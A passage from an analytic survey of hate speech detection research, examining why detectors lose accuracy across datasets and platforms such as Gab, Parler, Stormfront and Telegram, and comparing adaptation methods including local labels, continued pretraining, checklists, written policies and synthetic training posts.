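Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, examined the two detectors with the best published results on Twitter, both trained and tested on the Waseem tweets. According to Yin and Zubiaga, the macro-averaged F1 of both fell by about 30 points on HatEval, the collection of tweets about immigrants and women also used to train Twitter-roBERTa.

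Part of that fall happened because the original scores were too high. One team had extracted features from the training and test tweets together, so its program had already processed the tweets it was tested on. The other had copied hateful tweets to balance the classes before dividing the data for cross-validation. Its detector could therefore train on one copy of a tweet and be tested on another, which means its score partly reflected memorization.

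BERT also loses accuracy, though somewhat less. Yin and Zubiaga report that when Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019) trained BERT on one of four Twitter datasets and tested it on another, its F1 fell by 2 to 30 points.

Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media*, did the largest comparison of this kind. They kept only the Twitter data from 13 datasets, which left 83,230 tweets, a third of them hateful. They trained an SVM and four BERT-family models on the individual datasets and tested each on the others. Models generally did best on the dataset they were trained on. One trained partly on tweets with the phrase "call me sexist, but" had a macro-averaged F1 of 87 on similar tweets and 52 on another dataset that was also largely about sexism. The platform and the subject were the same, so the 35-point drop must come from the choice of tweets and the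 annotators' standards.

The target of the hatred also matters. Antypas and Camacho-Collados's strongest type of model, trained on a set of racist and sexist tweets, scored 9.8 on tweets about prejudice against East Asians during the pandemic. Labeling every tweet hateful would have scored 49, because nearly all the test tweets were.

The best model trained on one dataset averaged 61.0 over the test sets, and the best model trained on all the datasets averaged 70.7. The second figure doesn't measure how well a detector generalizes to new datasets, because that model had trained on part of every dataset in the test.

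### Moving detectors to other platforms

Wich, Gorniak and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing an Abusive Language Classification Framework for Telegram*, trained six German BERT models on existing collections of abusive posts, mostly tweets, and tested them on 1,149 messages from public Telegram channels. They found the channels by starting with 51 run by known hate actors and following mentions and forwarded messages. The macro-averaged F1 fell by about 12.5 points on average. They compared this with the average loss of 18.1 points that Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck found when BERT was moved between collections of tweets. The drop from tweets to Telegram was smaller, but the comparison is rough because the languages and labels differ.

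The best of the six models, trained on tweets about Covid-19, fell from a macro-averaged F1 of 82.3 on its own test tweets to 71.9 on Telegram messages. This is a fairly good test of the platform's effect, because the tweets and the Telegram messages were labelled under the same scheme and covered similar subjects and a similar period. About 21% of the test tweets were abusive, as estimated from the model's scores, against 15.8% of the Telegram messages, but this difference would account for only about one point of the drop.

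That leaves roughly nine points, but the choice of messages probably accounts for some of them. Wich and colleagues picked 50 messages that each of seven classifiers (the six models and Perspective) had flagged and 50 that each had passed, then added others by topic. The test must therefore contain many more of the classifiers' false alarms than an ordinary day on Telegram. Message length may account for some of the rest. A Telegram message can run to about 41,000 characters, so Wich and colleagues split long ones into parts and called the whole message abusive if any part was. A long harmless message therefore has more chances than a tweet to be wrongly flagged.

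In *Automated hate speech detection and span extraction*, Zhou, Caines and colleagues (2022) tested an SVM, BERT and CNN-GRU (an older kind of neural network) on three sets of posts: HatEval tweets, posts from the hacking site HackForums, and posts from Stormfront and Incels combined. They trained one version of each detector on 9,000 HatEval tweets and another on those tweets plus 1,800 forum posts. The best F1 on the extremist forums came from BERT trained only on tweets, though adding forum posts improved the SVM on all three tests.

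This result is weak evidence that forum data is useless. Only 306 of the 1,800 forum posts were hateful. An SVM trained on tweets labelled the posts it could classify confidently, and the researchers labelled only the rest, so the SVM's confident mistakes remained in the new data.

On tweets, the SVM flagged half of the harmless posts. On HackForums it flagged only 6% of them but missed 74% of the hateful ones, and on the extremist forums it missed 55%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the cause is that HatEval covers only hatred of women and immigrants. For example, the SVM missed a HackForums post that called some people "gay and useless", and it did better on the extremist forums, where much of the hatred is of women. Its accuracy on HackForums was 82.6%, but the other figures imply that about 17% of those posts were hateful, so a program that flagged nothing would have been about as accurate.

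Saleem, Dillon and colleagues (2017), in *A Web of Hate*, came closer to isolating the platform's effect. They avoided the problem of labels by counting every comment in a hateful community as hateful and random comments from elsewhere as harmless. They trained a logistic regression on comments from Reddit communities that attacked Black people, fat people or women, then tested it on communities with the same names on Voat and on separate websites devoted to the same hatred. Every test used the same labelling rule and equal numbers of hateful and harmless comments.

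| Target of the hatred | F1 on Reddit | F1 on Voat | F1 on a separate forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Fat people | 0.77 | 0.79 | – |
| Women | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

Changing the platform lowered the score by six points at most, and the score rose twice on Voat and once on a forum. Changing the target group lowered it far more. Training the detector on insults against Black people, for example, did little to help it recognize insults against fat people. When Saleem and colleagues trained it on hatred of one group and tested it on hatred of another, all within Reddit, the F1 was between 0.32 and 0.51.

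The classifier may succeed partly by recognising a subject instead of an attitude, since people on a fat-hating forum talk a lot about weight. Saleem and colleagues checked this by asking it to separate hateful communities from support groups for the same people, which share much of the vocabulary. Its F1 was 0.85 for fat people and 0.82 for Black people, so it had learned more than the subject. The labels are still crude, because they count ordinary banter on a hateful forum as hateful. Voat was also an easy test, because its design and users were similar to Reddit's. Saleem and colleagues expected more difficulty on sites with short posts, such as Twitter.

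### A random day on Twitter

The tests so far used posts that researchers had selected in some way. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides a control case from Twitter, the platform most detectors were trained on. It samples 240,000 tweets at random from everything posted on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four countries where people mainly tweet in English. Three trained annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and all three agreed on 93.4% of them. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. The tweets were collected ten minutes after they were posted, so Twitter's moderators had little time to remove the worst ones.

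Tonneau and colleagues tested public classifiers, Perspective and two small language models on these tweets, on older academic datasets and on HateCheck. HateCheck is a set of short sentences that researchers wrote to test known difficulties one at a time, such as a negated insult or a slur that the writer only quotes. Across all the models and languages, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. These are the results for English:

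| | Academic datasets | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 58.9 | 95.1 | 10.1 |
| Best public classifier | 38.2 | 82.2 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 38.8 | 88.5 | 4.6 |
| Aya 23 (8 billion parameters) | 36.1 | 87.4 | 3.5 |

Most of the public classifiers were trained on tweets, so the platform in the last column was not new to them. The language models date from 2024 and were small even then, so current ones may do better.

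The contrast between the columns also exaggerates how much the detectors deteriorated. Guessing would score an average precision equal to the share of hateful text, which is 0.4% for the English tweets and about two thirds for HateCheck's English sentences. Perspective's 10.1% on the tweets is therefore about 25 times what guessing would score, while its 95.1% on HateCheck is less than one and a half times. The 10.1% is also uncertain, because only about 80 of the 20,000 tweets are hateful.

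### What prevalence does to precision

The odds formula gives a detector's precision if the first bracket is replaced by the detector's recall divided by the share of harmless posts it flags. If a detector catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones on every platform, this ratio is always 80/5 = 16, so its precision depends only on how common hate speech is.

| Posts | Share hateful | Hateful posts flagged per 10,000 | Harmless posts flagged per 10,000 | Precision |
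|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tweets | 0.7% | 56 | 497 | 10% |
| All of Parler, by Israeli and Tsur's estimate | 3.3% | 264 | 484 | 35% |
| Random posts in the Gab Hate Corpus | 8% | 640 | 460 | 58% |
| Israeli and Tsur's labelled Parler posts | 35% | 2,800 | 325 | 90% |

The same detector would look excellent on the labelled Parler posts and nearly useless on Twitter. This calculation also casts doubt on a result of Saleem and colleagues, who tested their detector on sets with one hateful comment to every 10, 100 or 1,000 harmless ones and found similar performance. Recall can stay similar across such sets, but the precision of 87% and recall of 77% on the forum for hatred of Black people imply that the detector flagged about 11.5% of harmless comments. With 100 harmless comments to each hateful one, its precision would be about 6%.

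The 5% in the example is optimistic compared with the results for the detectors that Tonneau and colleagues tested. They calculated that moderators who reviewed the highest-scoring 10% of a day's tweets would catch 70% to 90% of the hate speech in most of the languages and countries. If moderators caught 80%, they would read 1,000 of 10,000 tweets and find 56 hateful ones, a precision of 5.6%. For English, 10% of a day's tweets is 5.1 million. Reviewing only 1% would catch 20% to 40% of the hate speech in most of the languages and countries.

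Low prevalence does not explain why ready-made detectors did badly on Parler, since the labelled posts there contained 50 times as much hate speech as a random sample of tweets. But prevalence affects precision, so a difference in precision between Parler's labelled posts and random tweets should not be attributed to the platform.

### Offensive posts and unexpected targets

The example treats all non-hateful posts alike, but detectors mistake some for hate speech much more often than others. In the random tweets, offensive posts were between 2.5 times (French) and 19 times (Portuguese) as common as hateful ones, and detectors often gave them high scores. On average, offensive posts made up 32.3% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each set. In English they outnumbered hateful tweets even at the top of the list.

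Offensive tweets that are not hateful can lower a detector's precision considerably. Suppose a sample of 10,000 tweets contains 70 hateful, 700 offensive and 9,230 neutral ones, and a detector flags 80% of the hateful tweets, 30% of the offensive ones and 1% of the neutral ones. It would flag 56 hateful, 210 offensive and 92 neutral tweets, a precision of 16%. If the sample had only 100 offensive tweets and 9,830 neutral ones, the precision would be about 30%.

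Tonneau and colleagues found that many of the neutral tweets with high scores reported or quoted somebody else's hate speech. Others were replies that might have been hateful, but nobody could tell without seeing the tweet they answered.

The hateful tweets that detectors missed were disproportionately political. The annotators counted "Greens are vermin" as hate speech, and by that standard political hatred made up 66% of the hate in German. Few academic datasets cover political hatred, so a classifier trained on them would miss such a tweet. Classifiers may have missed abuse of Democrats in the labelled Parler posts for the same reason. The three annotators also disagreed more often on the missed tweets than on hateful tweets in general.

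Tonneau and colleagues compared the targets in existing datasets with the targets in random tweets from each language or country. The better the two matched, the higher the detectors' average precision (a correlation of 0.76). The number of labelled posts available made no significant difference. The correlation is based on only 12 cases, and India, which had the highest average precision, also had the most hate speech. More hate speech raises average precision whatever the detector has learned. Still, the result agrees with Saleem and colleagues' finding that detectors fail when the target changes.

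### Why Perspective did better than most academic classifiers

Perspective had the highest average precision on the random tweets in every language except German, where the best public classifier was slightly ahead (19.3% against 18.8%). Perspective probably did well partly because Tonneau and colleagues used its identity attack score instead of its toxicity score. They also evaluated its ranking of the tweets, so a badly chosen cut-off could not worsen its results as it did in the audit of commercial services.

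Their explanation is that Jigsaw optimised Perspective for text it had not seen before, while academic researchers usually optimise for a score on one dataset. Jigsaw's retraining may also have helped. A classifier that has learned to recognise tweets about football commentators has no such advantage when it is tested on posts from a random day.

Nigeria is the exception, where a public classifier reached 30.9% and Perspective only 8.6%. Tonneau and colleagues had based their annotation guidelines partly on the definition and instructions behind that classifier's training data, so it was trained and tested on nearly the same meaning of "hateful". It was also trained on Nigerian tweets. The effects of these two advantages can't be separated, but together they outweighed Jigsaw's resources.

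Perspective led in English by only about one point, and no detector was good enough to remove posts without human review.

### What remains specific to alternative platforms

The clearest remaining difference is vocabulary, such as the in-group terms of Stormfront and Incels, but it seems to have a modest effect on scores. de Kock and colleagues raised the macro-averaged F1 of a radical-content detector by 3.6 and 5.2 points on two tasks by training it further on posts from extremist forums. The detector improved even when the posts came from an unrelated ideology, so some of what it learned must be common to such forums rather than one forum's jargon. These gains are a fraction of the 12 to 30 points that detectors commonly lose between collections. They are only a lower limit on the effect of vocabulary, though, since further training may recover just part of what is missing.

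Alternative platforms also differ in whom their users attack. Stormfront users mainly attack Jews, and users of the Incels forum mainly attack women. A detector trained on HatEval would miss much of Stormfront's hate speech, but it would miss the same posts if they appeared on Twitter. The failure comes from the training data, but it is more visible on these platforms because they gather people who dislike the same groups.

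Lax moderation probably makes detection easier in some ways. More of the posts are hateful, which raises precision, and open slurs stay up, which raises recall. For these reasons, a detector should do better on a random sample of Gab posts than on a random sample of tweets. If it did worse, vocabulary or indirect wording would be a much more convincing explanation than it is now. The Gab Hate Corpus is a labeled random sample, so it could be used for this test, although its annotators used a different definition from Tonneau and colleagues'.

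Current evidence suggests that the platform itself lowers F1 by between zero and about ten points. The lower figure comes from Voat, which resembled the site the detector was trained on. The higher comes from Telegram, where the choice of test messages probably inflated the loss. Neither result is a good guide to 4chan, whose anonymous users write short replies that often make sense only alongside an image.

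## Adapting detectors to alternative platforms

Researchers have four main ways to improve a detector for a site such as Gab or Stormfront. They can label posts from the site, continue a model's pretraining on unlabelled posts from it, train on several other platforms at once, or give a large language model written instructions. Labels from the site help most, often raising F1 by eight points or more over training on other datasets, but somebody has to read thousands of posts to produce them. Continued pretraining has mostly added one to five points in English, and special methods for training across platforms have added about one. With some models, written instructions work almost as well as labels from the site, but these models either produce many false alarms or run very slowly.

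### Labels from the platform itself

Fine-tuning on Parler posts clearly beat the ready-made detectors in Israeli and Tsur's comparison. Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026), in *From Specialization to Generalization*, measured more directly how much a dataset's own labels help. They trained Qwen3, an open language model with four billion parameters, on 36 English datasets with about 650,000 examples, then repeated the training with one dataset's labels left out. Two of their test sets include Gab posts. HateXplain also contains tweets, and EDOS, a sexism dataset, also contains Reddit posts. The table gives macro-averaged F1 scores.

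| | HateXplain | EDOS (sexist or not) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, prompted | 40.8 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3, prompted | 46.8 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3, trained on the other 35 datasets | 60.1 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3, trained on this dataset alone | 69.1 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3, trained on all 36 | 69.5 | 83.7 |

Training on the local labels added eight or nine points, even for a model already trained on 35 other datasets, including the Gab Hate Corpus. Once the model had the local labels, the other 35 datasets made little difference. Some of the gain must come from learning how these particular annotators distinguish hateful from offensive content, as probably happened on Parler.

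It is less clear how many labels a site needs, because Edman and colleagues did not measure how scores rise with the number of local posts. The closest evidence is from *PersonaHate*, in which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained DeBERTa, a BERT variant, on posts that language models had written and other models had labelled, then tested it on four outside benchmarks. Its average F1 was 64.5 with 2,000 posts about one target group from one generator, 72.6 with 2,000 posts spread over 34 groups and eight generators, and 77.6 with 67,000 posts of the same variety. The added variety gained eight points, and using over thirty times as many posts gained only five more. A few thousand varied posts therefore seem a sensible first target, and Israeli and Tsur's Parler model had about 5,600. Real posts are messier than artificial ones, so the true number could be higher.

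The most laborious part of adapting a detector is finding hateful posts to label. Israeli and Tsur estimated that 2.13% of posts on Gab are hateful. At that rate, a random sample would need about 47,000 posts to include 1,000 hateful ones, and three annotators per post would have to make about 141,000 judgements. Using an existing detector to select likely hateful posts reduces the reading, but it reintroduces the sampling bias of the Parler data.

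A team also needs labeled posts to check whether the adaptation worked. To estimate recall to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, it needs about 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 385 hateful posts, which means labeling roughly 18,000 random posts from Gab. Summary figures from smaller or easier tests can mislead. Nge and colleagues report accuracies of 89.7% to 93.2% for six models trained on Stormfront posts. If about 11% of those posts were hateful, as in the full Stormfront dataset, a program that flagged nothing would be about 89% accurate.

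Labelled data also goes out of date. For Italian tweets, Florio and colleagues advised using training posts at most six months older than the posts a detector classifies. Nobody seems to have measured this on Gab or Parler. Updating an old training set may take fairly little new data, though. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on New-Wave Hate, a benchmark covering six subjects, including Covid-19 vaccines, the Capitol riot and the war in Ukraine, that became prominent after researchers had collected most training data. A detector trained on 13 older datasets had an F1 of 61.1, which rose to 72.7 after further training on 540 artificial posts, about 90 per subject. Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose from 61.0 to 76.7.

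Part of that gain probably comes from a difference in definition, as with the abuse of politicians in the Parler data. Most definitions of hate speech don't cover abuse in an argument about masks or the Capitol riot, so the 540 posts may have taught the detector the benchmark's broader definition as well as the new subjects.

### Unlabelled text from the forums

Continuing a model's pretraining requires no labels, only a lot of text from the site. The model learns to fill in blanked-out words in forum posts until its representation of a word like "roping" reflects how the forum's users write. A developer then fine-tunes it on whatever labeled data exists.

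In 2020, Tommaso Caselli and colleagues released HateBERT, the best-known early example of an adapted detector, after continuing BERT's pretraining on about 1.5 million messages from communities that Reddit had banned. Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2023), in *Cross-Platform and Cross-Domain Abusive Language Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compared it with five other detectors. HateBERT had the highest macro-averaged F1 (66.9) on posts from Reddit, the source of its extra text. On Stormfront it scored 63.8, below the 67.7 of an ordinary model trained on labels from several sites. The two models were trained on different labels, so the difference is not purely the effect of the Reddit text.

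*ALBERT*, a Stanford student project, continued pretraining BERT models on posts from Parler or 4chan. These models were more accurate than plain BERT on Gab and Reddit test sets, but plain BERT remained the best on Twitter. This is what one would expect if the models learned something specific to fringe sites from the extra text.

The largest experiment is by de Kock and colleagues, who used about 9 million posts from each of Stormfront and Incels. They started with XLM-T, a multilingual relative of BERT already further pretrained on social media posts. They fine-tuned each version on 2,650 English posts, mostly jihadist or far-right, to rate how urgently a post needs intervention on a five-point scale and to place it on a six-level scale of radicalisation, from neutral to calls for action against others. They also tried training the model to predict each post's ideology at the same time,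 and they tested hate speech detection on HatEval tweets. All the figures are macro-averaged F1 scores.

| Extra text | Urgency | Radicalisation | Radicalisation, with ideology | Hate against immigrants | Hate against women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6 | 56.4 | 56.9 | 77.0 | 78.8 |
| Incels | 68.1 | 59.6 | 62.1 | 76.0 | 79.9 |
| Stormfront | 63.8 | 59.6 | 59.1 | 78.1 | 78.8 |
| Both | 66.7 | 60.0 | 61.3 | 76.9 | 79.4 |

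The headline gains of 3.6 and 5.2 points are both for radicalisation. The larger one came from training on Incels text alone, although the labelled posts had little to do with incels. De Kock and colleagues take this as a sign that radical communities share features of language. But any large body of informal forum posts might have helped a model pretrained on tweets. They did not test this by running the same training on 9 million posts from a harmless forum.

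Extra training on forum text improved hate speech detection by at most 1.1 points, and only when the forum matched the target of the hatred. Stormfront text helped with hatred of immigrants and Incels text with hatred of women, while Incels text slightly lowered the score for hatred of immigrants. These tests used tweets, which rarely contain a forum's vocabulary, so the gain might be larger on Stormfront's own posts. In French, most versions scored lower on radicalisation after the extra training, presumably because the forum text is mostly English.

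This method takes little labour because nobody has to read and rate the posts, but it requires collecting millions of them, several days of computing, and a model whose weights the developer can change.

### Whether filtered pretraining leaves models ignorant

Language model developers commonly remove toxic text from pretraining data so that the models won't produce it. De Kock and colleagues object that this makes the models unsuitable for detecting such text, and suggest using separate models for generating text and for monitoring it. They also point to evidence that such filtering makes models worse at representing other communities, including queer ones.

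Their own results support the objection as it applies to vocabulary, since Llama 3.3 misread much of the Incels forum's jargon when it had no example posts. But giving it ten posts per word corrected most of those errors, so the problem was more that it didn't know particular words than that it couldn't understand them.

There is also good evidence that models trained on filtered text still learn plenty of hateful language. When Zhang and colleagues asked eight language models to write monologues for prejudiced characters, Llama 3.1 complied with 99.2% of the prompts. A panel of other models judged 18.7% of its monologues to be hate speech, a share that was low partly because half the prompts asked for positive views. Human annotators mistook 59% of a sample of monologues from all eight models for human writing. Nine million posts from Stormfront improved detection by only 1.1 points, less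 than we would expect if missing toxic text were the main reason for poor detection. None of these results isolates the effect of filtering, which would require comparing two models trained on the same text with and without the filter. Still, they suggest that a moderator can repair most of the damage from filtering by supplying a glossary.

### Training on several platforms at once

The simplest way to make a detector less dependent on one site is to train it on labelled posts from many. Khondaker and colleagues cite Joni Salminen and colleagues' 2020 study as an example, but argue that such a model can still rely on clues that work on only one of those sites, such as mentions of football in one collection of sexist tweets.

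Their own method, SCL-Fish, tries to discourage this. During training, each batch of posts yields a gradient, a list of the changes to the model's weights that would reduce its errors on that batch. With two platforms, the method minimises

average error − γ (G₁ · G₂)

where G₁ and G₂ are the gradients from the two platforms and γ sets how much their agreement counts. Suppose a Twitter batch calls for raising the weight of "vermin" by 2 and that of "football" by 1, while a Wikipedia batch calls for raising "vermin" by 2 and lowering "football" by 1. The product is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3. Without the disagreement over football it would be 4 or more, so training favours solutions that rely on "vermin".

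Computing this product directly is slow, so SCL-Fish trains a copy of the model on one batch from each platform in turn, then moves the original part of the way towards the copy. It also trains the model to represent abusive posts similarly to each other and differently from normal posts, whatever platform they came from.

Khondaker and colleagues trained on Twitter, Wikipedia, and Facebook and YouTube comments, and tested on eight other collections. These are the macro-averaged F1 scores:

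| | Gab | Stormfront | Reddit | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT | 50.4 | 63.8 | 66.9 | 61.6 |
| Pooled training | 59.1 | 67.7 | 64.3 | 64.7 |
| SCL-Fish | 57.4 | 67.8 | 65.7 | 65.4 |

SCL-Fish beat plain pooling by 0.7 points on average but did worse on Gab. The Gab result means little, because 96% of the test posts were abusive. A program that flagged every post would score 49, about the same as HateBERT. The posts came from Qian and colleagues' collection, in which only 43% are hateful, so Khondaker and colleagues seem to have lost most of the harmless ones. The Stormfront posts were also the validation set they used while developing the models.

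Another approach accounts for differences between platforms in whom users attack. *Causality Guided Disentanglement for Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection* (Sheth, Moraffah and colleagues, 2023) presents CATCH, a model that splits its numerical representation of each post into two parts. The model learns to predict the target, such as a race or religion, from one part and whether the post is hateful from the other. It uses only the second part to classify the post. A decoder learns to reconstruct the post from both parts, so that neither loses too much information.

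Sheth and colleagues call the part of the representation that determines the classification "causal". They assume that a platform influences who is targeted but does not change the nature of hatred. This assumption ignores differences in vocabulary and irony between platforms. The table shows macro-averaged F1 on Gab posts.

| Labels from | CATCH | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 0.67 | 0.63 |
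| Reddit | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| YouTube | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Gab | 0.82 | 0.89 |

CATCH outscored HateBERT by about one point on average over the three other platforms. Labels from Gab raised CATCH's score by at least 15 points and HateBERT's by at least 26. CATCH also needs labels for the target of each post. *Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection with Weakly Supervised Causal Disentanglement* (2024) describes a successor, HATE-WATCH, that does not need them.

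The Twitter and Gab posts in this experiment both came from HateXplain, so the same project labelled them. HateBERT trained on the tweets scored 0.86 on other tweets and 0.63 on Gab. The share of hateful posts, 26.5% on Twitter and 75.5% on Gab, explains some of this 23-point loss. A detector that caught 80% of hateful posts and flagged 7% of harmless ones on both sites would score about 0.87 on the Twitter set and 0.80 on the Gab set. That leaves roughly 17 points, considerably more than Wich and colleagues' detector lost on Telegram. The way the HateXplain team picked posts from each site could account for part of the remainder. The treatment of offensive posts could too, because HateXplain labels them separately and Sheth and colleagues used only two labels. Still, the result is a reason to expect a bigger platform effect on Gab than on Telegram.

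Training on a wide variety of data seems to help more than either special method. Training on 35 other datasets raised Qwen3's score by 13 points on HateXplain and nine on EDOS, compared with prompting the same model. But Edman and colleagues found that it lowered the score on six of their 17 tasks.

### Definitions, checklists and written policies

A large language model can classify posts from a site with no labeled data, but its performance depends greatly on the question it is given. Edman and colleagues had GPT-5 mini sort HateXplain posts into hateful, offensive and normal without defining the categories, and it scored only 40.8. Zhang and colleagues removed the offensive posts and asked only about hate. On that version, Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 81.6, DeepSeek V4-Flash 83.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 87.5, compared with about 60 for flagging every post. These models now have newer successors,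 but the gap suggests that the main difficulty is telling hatred from mere insult, and a great many posts on Gab are close to that line. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 fell to 48.0 on another benchmark, whose annotators had used a different scale.

A checklist replaces the single question with several narrower ones. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, ask a model ten yes-or-no questions about each post, in separate runs so that one answer can't influence another. The questions cover whether the post

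- targets a protected group
- is hostile to it
- uses a slur
- dehumanises the group
- blames it for society's problems
- calls for excluding it
- threatens it or wishes it harm
- encourages violence
- endorses the message instead of quoting it
- would make a reasonable member of the group feel attacked.

A decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no branches learned from labelled posts, turns the answers into a verdict. For the earlier example, "I wish Muslims well, but they are by nature less honest than other people," a model that interpreted the post correctly would answer yes to the questions about target, hostility, endorsement and feeling attacked, and no to the other six. A tree could flag the post on the first two answers, even though it contains no slur or threat, and a moderator could see which answers led to the flag.

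Girón and colleagues tested the method on Stormfront with trees trained only on other datasets. The scores are AUCs, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Asked directly | Checklist, no Stormfront labels | Fine-tuned on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.726 | 0.708 | 0.927 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.765 | 0.850 | 0.940 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.800 | 0.877 | 0.945 |
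| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 0.806 | 0.877 | 0.950 |
| Mistral, 24 billion | 0.815 | 0.921 | 0.934 |

The checklist added seven to eleven points for all but the smallest of these models. With the 24-billion-parameter Mistral, it came within about a point of fine-tuning on Stormfront labels and beat a BERT model fine-tuned on the same labels (0.845). This is the best result for a method that needs no local labels.

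When the training labels come from elsewhere, the checklist's main advantage is more stable performance. A Mistral model fine-tuned on HateXplain scored only 0.670 on Stormfront, while the same model with a checklist tree trained on HateXplain scored 0.923. The two methods tied after training on Measuring Hate Speech, a broader dataset. However, a checklist doesn't teach the model vocabulary it lacks. If the model takes "skypes" to mean software, it will answer no to the question about a protected group, and the other nine answers are unlikely to correct the classification.

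A written policy can supply that vocabulary, because a moderator can add a line explaining a new code on the day it appears. It is hard, though, to get a model to follow the text rather than its general sense of what is offensive. To train the policy-reading model that Karg used, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (*CoPE*, 2025) wrote many policies that contradict one another and labelled the same posts under each. "Close the border. We have enough criminals already" might violate a strict policy but not a permissive one, so a model can only label it correctly under both by using the policy text.

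On ETHOS, a set of YouTube and Reddit comments, CoPE and GPT-4o both had an F1 of 84%. CoPE had 80% precision and 88% recall, while GPT-4o had 91% and 78%. On Chakrabarti and colleagues' own hate speech test, CoPE scored 91% and GPT-4o 87%. CoPE runs on a single graphics card and has nine billion parameters, which the researchers put at about 1% of the size of the leading models.

The method has limits on alternative platforms. Chakrabarti and colleagues kept only policies that software applied almost identically in two different wordings. They also avoided rules that depend on the author's intentions, but much of the hate on /pol/ depends on those intentions. A platform may also have no hate speech policy to apply. Truth Social has no such rule, so Karg had to give the model the site's entire guidelines. Researchers who study such sites have to write their own policy, and their counts will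 depend on its wording.

Adding example posts to prompts has helped models define terms more than it has helped them classify posts. In tests by Edman and colleagues, no prompt with examples performed as well as the one without. Sheth and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few hateful and harmless posts from each platform, and it scored 0.64 on Gab, far below any model they had trained on Gab labels. A model can evidently learn a good deal about one word's meaning from ten posts, but little about how a particular group of annotators decided what was hateful.

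### Refusals and false alarms

Language models sometimes refuse to process hateful text. In *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, Im, Yuan and Färber (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful posts in inoffensive language. The models refused more often when a post was more toxic, or when it attacked people for their nationality, religion or political ideology. If models showed the same pattern when classifying posts, a researcher who dropped the refused posts would lose some of the most toxic ones and undercount attacks on these grounds.

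Refusals seem to be much rarer when the task is only to classify. On New-Wave Hate, Zhang and colleagues got unusable answers from Claude Opus 4.6 for 0.1% of posts and from Gemini 2.5 Flash for 0.025%. De Kock and colleagues got a few refusals when they asked for definitions, mostly with the prompt that did not mention their research. When a model gives no answer, Girón and colleagues use whichever of "yes" or "no" is the more probable next word. This keeps every post in the count, but the resulting answers may be little better than guesses.

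A model can also return an answer for every post and still miss nearly all the hateful ones. Of the posts annotators labelled hateful, Gemini 2.5 Flash found only 1% of those about the Capitol riot and 3% of those about masks. It may have applied a narrower definition of hate speech than the annotators did, in which case a written policy would help more than a new model.

False alarms are the bigger problem on most tests. Llama 3.1 caught 96% of the hateful posts in Chakrabarti and colleagues' test, but only 59% of the posts it flagged were hateful. Zhang and colleagues ran six models and moderation tools on 14,385 HateXplain posts, and their precision and recall imply the share of harmless posts that each flagged:

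| | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 45% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 97% | 30% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 26% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 76% | 22% |
| At least five of the six agree | 79% | 13% |

On a random sample of Gab posts in which 8% were hateful, GPT-4o mini would have a precision of about 16% at these rates, and the vote of five about 34%. Actual precision would probably be higher, since HateXplain's harmless posts are likely to resemble hate more than ordinary chat does. The models in the table are old, but any current model needs the same check before it is used to count hate across a whole site.

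### Artificial training posts

Labeled posts from the target platform are valuable but expensive, so language models might write the posts instead. Zhang and colleagues took posts from 4chan's /pol/ board, written between 2016 and 2019, that Perspective had scored above 0.7 for identity attack. They used GPT-4o to infer from each post what kind of person had written it. They combined these descriptions with 200,000 general ones, selected 2,285 that differed as much as possible from one another, and asked eight models to write short monologues as each character about 34 groups. Claude 3 Haiku complied with only 12% of the prompts.

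This produced 791,283 usable texts. Six models and tools then classified each one, and a text was labelled hate speech if at least four of them classified it that way. In a check of 400 texts, the labels matched the majority judgement of three human annotators 87% of the time. Writing the texts cost about $120 in fees and took 40 hours on a graphics processor, and labelling them took about 80 hours. By comparison, three people annotating 67,000 posts would have to make about 200,000 judgements.

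Training on 67,452 of these texts raised Llama 3.1's average F1 on four benchmarks from 70.7 to 78.4. On HateXplain, the benchmark with Gab posts, Llama 3.1 rose from 69.3 to 77.1, but a RoBERTa detector that had already trained on hard examples fell from 72.4 to 69.2. DeBERTa, trained only on the artificial texts, reached 71.3, some way below the large models that were only prompted. Zhang and colleagues had also used HateXplain to choose the four-vote rule, so it was not a completely independent test. The same models scored between 83 and 89 on a benchmark written by language models, which suggests that they learned machine-written hate best.

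The pipeline also leaves out much of what is distinctive about 4chan. Perspective scored only openly hostile posts above 0.7, so this threshold removed polite and coded posts at the start. Zhang and colleagues then used the remaining posts only to invent characters and deliberately kept the original wording out of the training data. A detector trained this way may learn about hatred of groups that existing datasets neglect, but it is unlikely to learn what the board's users meant by a new word.

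Another option is to make altered copies of real posts. Nge and colleagues report that this raised the accuracy of a simple word-weighting classifier on Stormfront from 89.7% to 98.2%, but lowered the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open model, from 93.2% to 91.3%. It is suspicious that such a simple classifier would beat a modern language model by about seven points. Copies of the same post may have been in both the training and the test data, as happened in one of the studies that Arango and colleagues re-examined.

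### Running a detector over a whole site

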